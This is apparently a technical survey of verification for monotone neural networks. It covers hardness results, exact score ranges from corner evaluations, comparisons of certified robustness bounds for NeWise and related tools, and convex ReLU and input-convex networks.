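A published result from geometry concerns a similar comparison. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study whether a ReLU network ever has a positive output. Their work connects this question to zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments. The segments from 0 to vectors a₁, …, aₙ form a zonotope whose furthest extent in direction x is

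ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x)

Deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-hard. It is equivalent to checking that the first zonotope's sum never exceeds the second's in any direction, which is a comparison of two scores with positive output weights. The vectors here can have entries of either sign and x ranges over all directions, so this hardness result does not directly cover non-negative networks on a box.

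Froese and colleagues also study how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs, d. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons has at most about n^d linear regions, and a verifier can check them one by one. With two or three inputs, this takes polynomial time, so exact comparison of two non-negative ReLU scores is practical for small controllers. For general ReLU networks, they prove that no algorithm can do much better than checking every region, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3SAT requires exponential time.

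### Input sets that are not boxes

The corner argument also fails when constraints link the inputs, because the constraints may exclude the corners. For example, inputs that represent shares of a budget must add up to 1, so they cannot all be at their highest values.

Such constraints can encode 3SAT with a single non-negative score. Keep score A, require xᵢ + zᵢ = 1 for every variable, and require the inputs for the three literals of each clause to add up to at least 1. Since zᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, the score becomes

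A = Σᵢ |2xᵢ − 1|

A reaches n only when every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and the clause constraints then ensure that the assignment satisfies the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. That clause's constraint forces its three inputs to be a total distance of at least 1 from their rounded values, so A is at most n − 2. Maximising one non-negative score under linear constraints is therefore NP-hard.

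A single budget constraint on the inputs is enough to make verifying a non-negative ReLU network NP-hard. Let each person in a social network be an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and sum ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) over all pairs who know each other. Under the constraint Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ k, with k a whole number, this convex function has a maximum at a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so the maximum is the largest number of pairs who know each other among any k people. It equals k(k − 1)/2 exactly when some k people all know one another, and deciding whether such a group exists is CLIQUE, a standard NP-complete problem.

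### Sums of sigmoids

Optimisation researchers met the sigmoid version of this problem in questions such as how to divide an advertising budget among groups of customers. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, study the problem

maximise f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each fᵢ is sigmoidal and linear or other convex constraints link the variables. A network with one hidden layer fits this form. Each neuron's weighted sum becomes a variable, and linear equations connect these variables to the inputs.

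Udell and Boyd prove the problem NP-hard using the example of maximising Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) over values between 0 and 1 that satisfy given linear equations. The maximum is 0 exactly when the equations have a solution in which every xᵢ is 0 or 1. But x(x − 1) is not an activation curve, since it falls and then rises on [0, 1]. It counts as sigmoidal under their definition, which includes any function that is convex, concave, or first convex and then concave, whether or not it increases.

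Paired inputs extend the proof to the ordinary sigmoid. With xᵢ + zᵢ = 1 and the same clause constraints as before, maximise

Σᵢ [σ(xᵢ − 1) + σ(zᵢ − 1)]

On [0, 1], both terms use the strictly convex part of the sigmoid. A pair therefore contributes most when x is 0 or 1, where its total is σ(0) + σ(−1) ≈ 0.769, compared with 0.755 at x = ½. The maximum is about 0.769n if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.027 lower if it is not. Every weight in this network is 0 or 1.

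Some instances can be solved quickly even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Udell and Boyd use branch-and-bound with a concave curve above each sigmoid. The method always converges, although it may take exponential time. They also report that solving the relaxed problem once, without branching, gives an error no larger than the sum of the m largest gaps between a sigmoid and its concave curve, where m is the number of linear constraints. This bound holds for any number of variables, so a problem with thousands of variables and two constraints can be close to convex. The bound is less useful for a wide hidden layer, because every neuron adds an equality constraint.

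### Explaining a prediction

The corner test also makes one kind of provable explanation easy to compute. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. To test a set, a verifier sets all the other features to their lowest values, then to their highest, and compares the two predictions.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use this test to remove unnecessary features one at a time. Their example is a classifier for student grades with the score

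max(0.3·quiz + 0.6·exam + 0.1·homework, project)

Every mark lies between 0 and 10, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. One student has marks 10, 10, 5 and 0, and receives an A. The algorithm frees each feature in turn and fixes it again if the two corner predictions differ:

| Feature freed | Grade at lower corner | Grade at upper corner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | keep fixed |
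| Exam | E | A | keep fixed |
| Homework | A | A | leave free |
| Project | A | A | leave free |

The quiz and exam marks alone therefore guarantee the A. The method calls the classifier twice per feature and needs no access to its weights. It works for any classifier whose predicted class is monotone, whatever its activations. Listing all such explanations can take exponential time, although Marques-Silva and colleagues found their enumeration method efficient in practice.

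A weaker guarantee requires only that the prediction hold with a given probability when the free features are random. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under this guarantee, finding an explanation with no removable part is intractable for general decision trees. The search stays tractable for monotone models with yes-or-no inputs if counting the inputs with a positive prediction is easy. This result rarely helps with neural networks, because counting the inputs that push even one weighted sum over a threshold is hard.

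### Finding the smallest explanation

The one-at-a-time method finds an explanation from which no feature can be dropped, but a different explanation may have fewer features. In *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) study the smallest sufficient explanation and the smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction. The size of the second set measures robustness against an attacker who may change a few inputs by any amount, rather than all inputs by a little.

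For ordinary ReLU networks with binary inputs, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends a reduction of this kind to real-valued inputs within a given distance. El Harzli and colleagues prove that the problem is only NP-complete for monotone networks with step activations, which jump from 0 to 1.

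Their proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each input selects a set, each hidden neuron switches on when a selected set contains its element, and the output switches on when all hidden neurons are on. If no sets are selected at first, the smallest change that alters the prediction selects a smallest cover.

El Harzli and colleagues then claim that both problems become solvable in polynomial time if the activations are non-decreasing, continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU and the sigmoid are. Their algorithm raises each input alone, ranks the inputs by the resulting score, and then raises them together in that order until the prediction changes. But this can miss the smallest set. Take the score

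ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3·ReLU(x₃)

with threshold 0.9, starting from (0, 0, 0) in the box [0, 1]³. Raising x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the score at 0, while raising x₃ gives 0.3. The algorithm therefore starts with x₃ and ends up changing all three inputs, although x₁ and x₂ alone give a score of 1.

The error is in a lemma that the score's slope with respect to each input is a fixed number for that input times a factor common to all inputs. This holds if the first layer has one neuron. With several neurons, the relative importance of the inputs depends on which neurons are active. In the example, x₁ affects the score only when x₂ is high.

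The set cover proof shows that the claim cannot be repaired unless P = NP. Each hidden step can be replaced by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as its input does. The ramp meets all the conditions of the claim and leaves the predictions on yes-or-no inputs unchanged, so a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve set cover.

In the acquaintance network with ReLUs, a threshold of k(k − 1)/2 − ½ and every input at 0, changing k inputs can push the output past the threshold exactly when some k people all know one another. Replacing each ReLU with σ(T(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1.5)) extends this to sigmoids. With m pairs, a value of T just above 2 ln(2m) keeps the total error below ½. Finding the smallest change therefore remains NP-hard for non-negative networks with either activation.

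The algorithm still produces valid explanations, so the sizes El Harzli and colleagues measured are upper bounds on the smallest possible sizes. They trained non-negative networks by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. On a loan dataset with 28 features, on average, changing 1.8 features was enough to alter the prediction, and sufficient explanations contained 27.6 features. This dataset is only partly monotone, and the network reached 60% accuracy on it, compared with 65.2% for the best published model.

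## Measured certified bounds on non-negative sigmoid networks

For a non-negative network, evaluating the lowest and highest corners of an input box gives the exact range of each score. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same range by bounding each sigmoid with a particular choice of straight lines. They tested their tool, NeWise, on 89 non-negative networks, and the results show how much other choices of lines can reduce the certified bounds.

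### Judging lines by the final scores

VeriNet and DeepCert choose their lines one neuron at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead judge a choice of lines by the score ranges it produces. For each class s, the lines give a linear function L_s below the score and another, U_s, above it. The lines are network-wise tightest if, for every class and every other valid choice with functions L′_s and U′_s,

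min L_s(x) ≥ min L′_s(x) and max U_s(x) ≤ max U′_s(x)

where x ranges over the box. If a verifier certifies a radius by comparing the score ranges of two classes, the network-wise tightest lines certify every radius that other lines do.

With one hidden layer, gradient methods can search for these lines efficiently. The neurons' input intervals depend only on the box, so one neuron's lines do not affect which lines are valid for another. For a fixed input, the lower bound is linear in the slopes and heights of the lines. Its minimum over the box is therefore concave in them, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

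A second hidden layer removes this property. Slopes from the first layer multiply slopes from the second, and a product ab is neither convex nor concave. It is not convex because halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), ab is 0.25, above the average of 0 at the two ends. It is not concave because halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), ab is 0.25, below the average of 0.5.

### Lines that are exact at the ends

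For deeper networks, NeWise uses its fixed rule, in which the upper line is exact at the right end u of the input interval and the lower line at the left end l. Among the valid lines with this property, NeWise takes the one with the least area between it and the curve. With k for the slope of the chord, this gives three cases:

| Slopes | Upper line | Lower line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ′(l) < k < σ′(u) | chord | tangent at l | [−4, 1] |
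| σ′(u) < k < σ′(l) | tangent at u | chord | [−1, 4] |
| σ′(l) and σ′(u) both below k | tangent at u | tangent at l | [−2, 2] |

The two end slopes cannot both exceed k, because the slope of an S-shaped curve first rises and then falls, and k is the average slope. The table therefore reduces to one rule: the upper line meets the curve at u with the smaller of the slopes k and σ′(u), and the lower line meets it at l with the smaller of k and σ′(l), because steeper lines would cross the curve.

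The rule also works for ReLU. When the interval crosses zero, it gives the chord above and the constant 0 below.

### Theorem 2

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that these lines are network-wise tightest if the weights meet two conditions:

- In the first layer, the weights in each column of the matrix are all positive or all negative.
- In every later layer, all weights are at least zero.

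A column contains the weights from one input to every first-layer neuron, so the first condition means that raising an input moves all these neurons in the same direction, as raising either income or debt does in the lender's network. First-layer weights can also be zero.

The proof has four steps:

1. Reversing the sign of every input with a negative column makes all the weights non-negative. Every neuron then has its lowest value at the lower corner and its highest at the upper corner.
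2. With non-negative weights, a lower bound on a score uses only lower lines. Their slopes are never negative, so the resulting linear function is lowest at the lower corner.
3. At that corner, each first-layer neuron's input is at the lower end of its interval, where its lower line equals the sigmoid. The second layer therefore receives exact values, which are the lower ends of its own intervals. Repeating this for each layer gives the network's true score at the lower corner. The upper bound works in the same way.
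4. No valid lower bound can exceed a score that the network actually produces, so no other lines can do better.

Zhang and colleagues' proof compares NeWise with an alternative set of lines layer by layer. Step 4 is shorter and slightly more general, because it applies to every sound method, including those that don't use lines.

Zhang and colleagues' example makes three negative weights of the earlier two-neuron network positive. With the weights they give, the output becomes 12σ(x₁ + x₂). NeWise computes the range [1.430, 10.570] on [−1, 1]², whose endpoints are 12σ(−2) and 12σ(2), the outputs at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1). One of the changed weights had subtracted one class score from the other, so the output is now the sum of the two scores rather than a margin.

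Bounding lines are therefore unnecessary for finding the range of a score on such a network, since IBP gives the same range with much less computation. On an MNIST network with three layers of 700 neurons, NeWise averaged 118 seconds per image, while the corner method needs two evaluations of the network for each radius.

The corner method requires that the activation never decrease in the deployed program. SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), takes less computation than the sigmoid it replaces and always increases in exact arithmetic. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. An input inside the box could then give an output slightly outside the range found at the corners.

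The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The function σ(x) − σ(−x) violates them, yet NeWise's lines give its exact range on [−1, 1], because σ(x) is largest where σ(−x) is smallest, and vice versa. A monotone output does not guarantee an exact range, however. The earlier margin 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) increases with both inputs, but NeWise's range for it is too wide.

### Results on 89 networks

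Zhang and colleagues trained 27 sigmoid, 30 tanh and 32 arctan networks with non-negative weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main comparison lists 22 of the sigmoid networks, and an appendix covers all 89. For each network, they took the first 100 test images, kept those that the network classified correctly and averaged the certified bounds. NeWise had the largest average on every network. These are some of the sigmoid results:

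| Network | NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet | RobustVerifier | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 100 | 0.0312 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers of 100 | 0.0315 | 0.0211 | 0.0214 | 0.0192 | 47% |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 | 27% |
| MNIST, 6-layer convolutional | 0.0968 | 0.0788 | 0.0778 | 0.0699 | 23% |
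| MNIST, 3 layers of 400 | 0.0061 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 3-layer convolutional | 0.0185 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 | 2% |

The gain tends to grow with depth. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, NeWise's advantage over VeriNet is about 15% with three or four layers, 19% with five, 26% with six and 47% with nine. A line that is not exact at the end of an interval makes the next layer's intervals too wide, and wider intervals require looser lines.

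*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces this effect through a small mixed-sign network, using tangent lines at the ends of each input interval. The computed intervals are exact in the first hidden layer, 15% and 21% too wide in the second, and 72% too wide at both outputs. On a non-negative network, these lines do not cause the error to grow this way.

The gains are larger for tanh. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 tanh neurons, NeWise certified an average bound of 0.0032, compared with 0.0013 for VeriNet and 0.0010 for RobustVerifier. The 207.77% gain over RobustVerifier is the study's largest increase in an average bound.

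The abstract gives a higher figure, an improvement of up to 251.28% "to certified lower robustness bounds". That figure is the increase in the standard deviation of the bounds across images, from 0.0008 with DeepCert to 0.0027 with NeWise, on a tanh network with three layers of 700 neurons. The average bound on that network rose by 170.99%, from 0.0016 to 0.0044. The introduction's figure of 122.22% for convolutional networks is also an increase in the standard deviation, and the corresponding average rose by 73.75%.

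Zhang and colleagues treat a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method responds better to differences between images. The standard deviation does not measure robustness, because raising every image's bound by the same amount would leave it unchanged.

### Accuracy

The non-negative networks classify about 90% of test images correctly on MNIST, 85% on Fashion-MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. Some of the unconstrained networks in the same study reach 99%. The CIFAR-10 averages exclude misclassified images, so they probably cover only about 40 images per network.

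Several architectures appear in the study both with and without the constraint. This table shows the largest average bound that any of the four tools certified for each version:

| Sigmoid network | Non-negative | Mixed-sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 | 0.0139 | 0.0087 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 200 | 0.0080 | 0.0091 |
| MNIST, 6-layer convolutional | 0.0968 | 0.0624 |
| MNIST, 3-layer convolutional, 2 filters | 0.0521 | 0.0607 |
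| CIFAR-10, 3 layers of 50 | 0.0206 | 0.0045 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-layer convolutional, 2 filters | 0.0185 | 0.0314 |

Neither the non-negative nor the mixed-sign networks have consistently larger certified bounds. The comparison does not isolate the effect of weight signs, because Zhang and colleagues trained the non-negative networks themselves and took the mixed-sign ones from public collections. A large certified bound can also mean that a network is insensitive to details that matter for classification. For example, the non-negative CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 50 neurons has a bound more than four times as large as its mixed-sign counterpart, but the non-negative CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about 60% of images.

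### Separate ranges for each class

The class check in Zhang and colleagues' theory compares separate score ranges, so it is conservative even when both ranges are exact. For an image and a non-negative network, it compares the predicted class's score after darkening every pixel by ε to the rival classes' scores after brightening every pixel by ε, even though these scores come from two different images.

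If the experiments used this check, IBP would have certified the same radii as NeWise on all 89 networks, because both give exact score ranges. The experiments did not include IBP. The reported gains would then also measure how much smaller the radii from the three sophisticated line rules are than those from IBP, a simpler method.

Lines can still help if the verifier bounds the margin directly. The earlier classifier with scores σ(x) + 0.1 and σ(x), computed with two separate neurons, always has a margin of 0.1. On [−1, 1], the lower bounds are:

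| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, from NeWise or IBP | −0.362 |
| NeWise's lines, applied to the margin | 0.031 |
| Tangents parallel to the chord, applied to the margin | 0.086 |

Both sets of lines prove robustness here because the terms in x cancel. Theorem 2 proves that certain lines are best for each score separately, but those lines are not the best ones for the difference between the scores.

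### Networks with weights of both signs

Theorem 2 does not cover networks with mixed-sign weights, but Zhang and colleagues also tested NeWise on the 20 such sigmoid networks from their earlier comparison. NeWise had the largest average certified bound on all 11 convolutional networks, exceeding the next best tool's by 0.6% to 5.8% on ten of them and by 35% on the other, an eight-layer MNIST network. On the nine fully connected networks, its average was below those of both DeepCert and VeriNet, by 5% to 12%, but above RobustVerifier's on seven.

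The 35% gain is uncertain because two papers report different bounds for NeWise on the eight-layer network. Zhang and colleagues report 0.1191, whereas Wu and colleagues, whose team includes four of the same researchers, report 0.0956. The two papers agree on the other three tools' bounds. With the lower figure, the gain over VeriNet is about 8%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that NeWise does well on convolutional networks because neurons in the same layer share weights, which makes such networks more likely to be monotone. But a shared filter can still contain weights of both signs, and NeWise's advantage disappears with tanh. On the five tanh convolutional networks that Wu and colleagues list, NeWise's average bounds are 17% to 20% smaller than those of DeepCert and VeriNet. On fully connected networks, NeWise's bounds are not always smaller. For an MNIST sigmoid network with six layers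 of 200 neurons, NeWise certified a bound of 0.0291, compared with 0.0283 for VeriNet and 0.0251 for DeepCert.

For mixed-sign networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues used the gradient search instead of the fixed rule. On an MNIST sigmoid network with 50 hidden neurons, the search certified an average bound of 0.0357, compared with 0.0279 for VeriNet, and took 0.33 seconds instead of 0.03. The largest gain in the main text for such networks, 160.66%, is again in a standard deviation. The appendix lists this gain as 122.57% for the same network and competing method. The two figures may differ because the search starts from random lines.

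Wu and colleagues' tool, DualApp, tries to correct for intervals that are too wide. It runs 1,000 random inputs from the box through the network and records the lowest and highest input that each neuron receives. The true interval contains this sampled interval and lies within the computed one. DualApp places its tangents at the ends of the sampled interval if those tangents are valid on the whole computed interval, and otherwise uses the same tangents as CROWN. The bounds are therefore correct even if the sample is poor, though they may be looser.

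Suppose the computed interval is [−2, 2] but the sampled inputs lie between −1 and 1. NeWise's upper line is the tangent at 2, which has height 0.776 at z = 1. DualApp uses the tangent at 1, which is a valid upper bound on all of [−2, 2] and equals the sigmoid's value of 0.731 at z = 1.

DualApp had the largest average bound on 16 of 17 sigmoid networks trained without a sign constraint. It beat the best rival by at most 4.2% on 15 of those 16, and by 19% on the other, the eight-layer MNIST network with the disputed NeWise result. DualApp's headline gain of 71.22% is over RobustVerifier, on the one network where NeWise beat DualApp. A later version, *A Tale of Two Approximations* (2023), keeps the same approach.

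DualApp cannot improve on NeWise's score ranges for a non-negative network, because those ranges are already exact. Random sampling would usually make them looser, since a random input is unlikely to be near a corner where every pixel is at its limit.

More recent verifiers do not depend on a single fixed rule. Shi and colleagues report that GenBaB, the splitting method described earlier, is part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2023 and 2024 verification contests. On [−2, 2], the α-sig method of Chevalier and colleagues can use the slopes of NeWise's tangents, among others. It can therefore use NeWise's lines where they give the best bound on a score and steeper lines where a margin requires them.

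## Non-negative ReLU networks: convexity and what it limits and certifies

Two evaluations give the exact range of a score over a box whether a non-negative network uses sigmoids or ReLUs. With ReLUs, however, non-negative weights make the network convex as well as monotone. Convexity rules out many functions that non-negative sigmoid networks can approximate, but it also provides guarantees that sigmoid networks lack.

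### Why the network is convex

A continuous function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex if the weights are non-negative, and applying ReLU to a convex function also gives a convex function. A non-negative ReLU network only repeats these two operations, so each of its neurons is a convex function of the input.

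The function min(x, 1) is monotone but not convex. It equals 0, 1 and 1 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a convex network N stays within e of it on [0, 2]. Then N(1) is at least 1 − e, and the average of N(0) and N(2) is at most ½ + e. Because N is convex, N(1) cannot exceed that average, so 1 − e ≤ ½ + e and e is at least ¼. The straight line x/2 + ¼ already achieves this error, so extra neurons and layers cannot reduce it. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x on [0, 1], where the error is at least 1/8.

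Sigmoids do not have this problem. The earlier staircase of K steep sigmoids uses only non-negative weights and levels off at 1, so it approximates min(x, 1) on [0, 2] with an error below 2/K.

Even functions that are both monotone and convex can be out of reach for ReLUs. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, prove this for max(x₁, x₂). The slope of a ReLU network with respect to an input is the sum of the weight products along all paths whose ReLUs are on. In a non-negative network, raising an input can only switch more ReLUs on, so no slope ever falls. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 therefore adds at least as much when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0:

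N(1, 1) − N(0, 1) ≥ N(1, 0) − N(0, 0)

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so any non-negative ReLU network is off by at least ¼ at one of these four points. Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the unit square also stays above a fixed constant.

### How many layers sigmoids need

Daniels and Velikova (2010), in *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks*, proved that non-negative sigmoid networks with at most k hidden layers can approximate any continuous monotone function of k inputs on a closed, bounded region.

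For one input, the proof approximates the function with a staircase. Each step adds the positive difference between one output level and the next, and a steep sigmoid approximates each step. With k inputs, the function passes a given level when the last input reaches a threshold, which falls as the other inputs rise. The negative of this threshold is therefore a non-decreasing function of the other k − 1 inputs, so a network with one layer fewer can approximate it. The extra layer adds the last input to this negative threshold and applies the step.

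One hidden layer is not enough for two inputs. Take a hidden neuron with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0. Its weighted sum is at least as large at (2, 0) as at (1, 1), and at least as large at (0, 2) as at (0, 0). If w₂ is the larger weight, the same holds with (2, 0) and (0, 2) swapped. Adding up all the neurons gives

N(2, 0) + N(0, 2) ≥ N(1, 1) + N(0, 0)

For min(x₁, x₂), this would mean 0 ≥ 1, so the network's error on [0, 2]² is at least ¼. The argument works for every non-decreasing activation.

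Mikulincer and Reichman use a similar example for step activations, but without the point (0, 0). Their definition allows an output bias, and with a bias of −1 a network can fit the other three points. The network has one neuron that switches on at x₁ = 1 and another that switches on at x₂ = 1. Adding (0, 0) fixes the example.

Their main result is that three hidden layers of step neurons are enough for any number of inputs, though the network may be huge. For a function whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points, their construction reaches an error of 0.1 with 800 neurons when there are two inputs, but needs about 10¹⁶ when there are ten.

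Some of this growth is unavoidable. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs that an unconstrained step network can approximate with polynomially many neurons in d, while a non-negative step network needs exponentially many to bring the error below ½. Two evaluations take little compute only if the network is small, so for such functions the sign constraint simplifies verification but requires a much larger network.

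### Adding concave pieces

A monotone network can also be piecewise linear without being convex. Sill's *Monotonic Networks* divides linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum over all groups. With x in one group and the constant 1 in another, this computes min(x, 1) exactly.

Sill proves that such min-max networks can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit cube. The proof uses a grid over the cube, with one group for each grid point. Each group equals the function's value at its grid point for all inputs at or below that point, and rises steeply for other inputs. The minimum over all groups then stays between the function's values at the grid points just below and just above the input.

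Sill tested the design on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's credit rating from ten financial ratios. The best min-max network had a squared error of 3.43 on unseen bonds, averaged over 200 random splits of the data, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary sigmoid network and 4.09 for a linear model.

According to Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, min-max networks are very difficult to train. They instead keep the usual layers and apply three activations to different neurons:

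- convex: ReLU(z)
- concave: −ReLU(−z), which equals min(z, 0)
- bounded: z, cut off below −1 and above 1

One concave neuron can represent min(x, 1), which equals 1 + min(x − 1, 0). A hidden layer that mixes convex and concave neurons can also fit x³ well, whose slope falls and then rises, but it cannot fit an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. A rising convex function never gets flatter and a rising concave one never gets steeper, so if their sum is flat at both ends, it is flat in between too. Runje and Shankaranarayana add the bounded activation for this reason, and their proof that the networks can approximate every monotone function relies on it.

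With more layers, the bounded activation is unnecessary. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that a concave layer followed by a convex one produces a bounded ramp:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − αx))

This function is 0 for x ≤ −0.5/α and 1 for x ≥ 0.5/α, and it approaches a step function as α grows. Three hidden layers are provably enough to approximate any monotone function if the layers alternate between activations that level off on the left, such as ReLU, and activations that level off on the right.

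The same idea works with ReLU alone if every weight is non-positive instead of non-negative. For example, min(x, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where both weights are −1. Two non-positive layers with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two non-negative layers with the concave activation between them. Such a network is therefore monotone if it has an even number of weight layers, and with four it can approximate any monotone function.

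All these designs keep the exact range from two evaluations, because each still computes a monotone function. They give up convexity.

Training can still be difficult. Sigmoids in a non-negative network easily start out on the flat parts of their curves, where the gradient almost vanishes. In a ReLU network with non-positive weights and zero biases, every first-layer neuron outputs zero for non-negative inputs. Sartor and colleagues avoid the constraint with a layer that computes

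W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of an ordinary weight matrix. Both terms are non-decreasing in x, so the layer is monotone whatever the weights.

The table compares this design with plain non-negative networks. The ReLU column comes from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, whose non-negative networks have the same structure as its other ReLU networks. The rest of the table comes from Sartor and colleagues.

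| Task | Non-negative ReLU | Non-negative sigmoid | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), accuracy | 67.3% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.1% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Blog comments, root-mean-square error | 0.168 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | | 89% | 94% |
| Car fuel consumption, mean squared error | | 10.31 | 7.34 |

Sigmoid networks do better than ReLU networks on all three tasks that the two studies share, as expected from the theory, but only slightly on loan defaults. Part of the difference may arise because the studies trained and tuned their networks separately. The tasks are also a weak test of the constraint because they require monotonicity in only a few features, such as 4 of 13 for COMPAS.

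### Minimising under linear constraints

Because the score is convex, a verifier can find its exact minimum over any polytope of inputs (a bounded region described by linear inequalities), not just a box. For each ReLU with weighted sum s and output y, the verifier keeps only the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s, then minimises the score. These constraints allow y to be too large, but lowering it to its true value never raises the score when all later weights are non-negative. The minimum is therefore exact, and a single linear program can find it without binary variables to track which ReLUs are active.

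Take the score

2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.2)

where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative shares of a budget and must add up to 1. The lower corner (0, 0) gives a score of 0, but the constraint excludes it. The linear program finds the true minimum, 0.6, at (0.2, 0.8).

This gives ReLU an advantage over the sigmoid. For a non-negative sigmoid network, maximising a score under linear constraints is NP-hard, and so is minimising it, because reversing every input and using σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) turns either problem into the other. For a non-negative ReLU network, only maximising is NP-hard. A verifier can therefore efficiently prove that the ReLU network's score stays above a threshold, but proving that it stays below a threshold is hard in general.

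### A certified radius from one gradient

A convex function also lies on or above each of its tangents. If f is a convex score and ∇f(x) is the list of its slopes at x, then for every change δ

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

At a kink, any slope that keeps the tangent below the function will do. As with the linear bounds for sigmoids, the right-hand side falls by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over a box of radius ε. If f(x) is positive, the score therefore stays positive for every

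ε < f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Other ways of measuring the change need a different norm of the gradient, called the dual norm. For example, consider the score

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁) − 0.25

At (1, 1), the score is 2.75 and the slopes are 3 and 2, which gives these radii:

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the slopes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
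| Largest change in any coordinate (box) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.55 |
| Euclidean distance | √13 ≈ 3.61 | 0.76 |
| Sum of all changes | 3 | 0.92 |

For a box, evaluating the network at the lower corner gives the true radius, 0.75. The tangent gives a smaller radius because the slopes drop to 1 and 0 once the first ReLU switches off. The corner method is therefore better for boxes on a non-negative network, but the tangent also works for the other two kinds of change.

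The formula is invalid for sigmoid networks. For example, the score σ(x) − 0.5 is positive only when x is positive, so the true radius at x = 2 is 2. The score there is 0.381 and the slope is 0.105, so the formula would wrongly certify a radius of 0.381/0.105 ≈ 3.63.

### Input-convex networks

The tangent argument needs convexity but not monotonicity, so some weights can be negative. Amos and colleagues introduced input-convex networks in 2017 to make use of this freedom. A hidden layer computes

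ReLU(Ah + Cx + b)

where h is the output of the previous layer and x is the original input. Only A, which connects one hidden layer to the next, and the output weights on hidden neurons must be non-negative. The first layer's weights and the direct connections C can have any sign, because a linear function of the input is convex whatever its signs.

An input-convex network can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is not monotone, and max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Bakaev and colleagues prove that an input-convex network needs n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. They cite a 2026 result that an unconstrained ReLU network needs only two hidden layers.

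Minimising the score of an input-convex network over a polytope is still a linear program, but two evaluations no longer give its range over a box, and finding the maximum is NP-hard even over a box. For example, an input-convex network can compute the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of people who know each other in the earlier network of acquaintances. The maximum of this sum over [0, 1]ⁿ is the largest number of these pairs that can be separated by dividing the people into two groups. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

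### Guarantees for one class

In some applications, only one kind of error matters. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents classifiers designed for such cases. They assign an input to the sensitive class, such as spam, when its convex score is above zero, and the gradient formula certifies each input assigned to that class.

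The formula gives no guarantee for the other class, because certifying an input with a negative score requires an upper bound on the score, and a tangent gives only a lower bound. Negating the score switches which class has the guarantee. Giving each class its own convex score does not help, because the difference between two convex functions is generally neither convex nor concave. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest using a convex score for the sensitive class and concave scores for all others, which makes every margin of the sensitive class convex.

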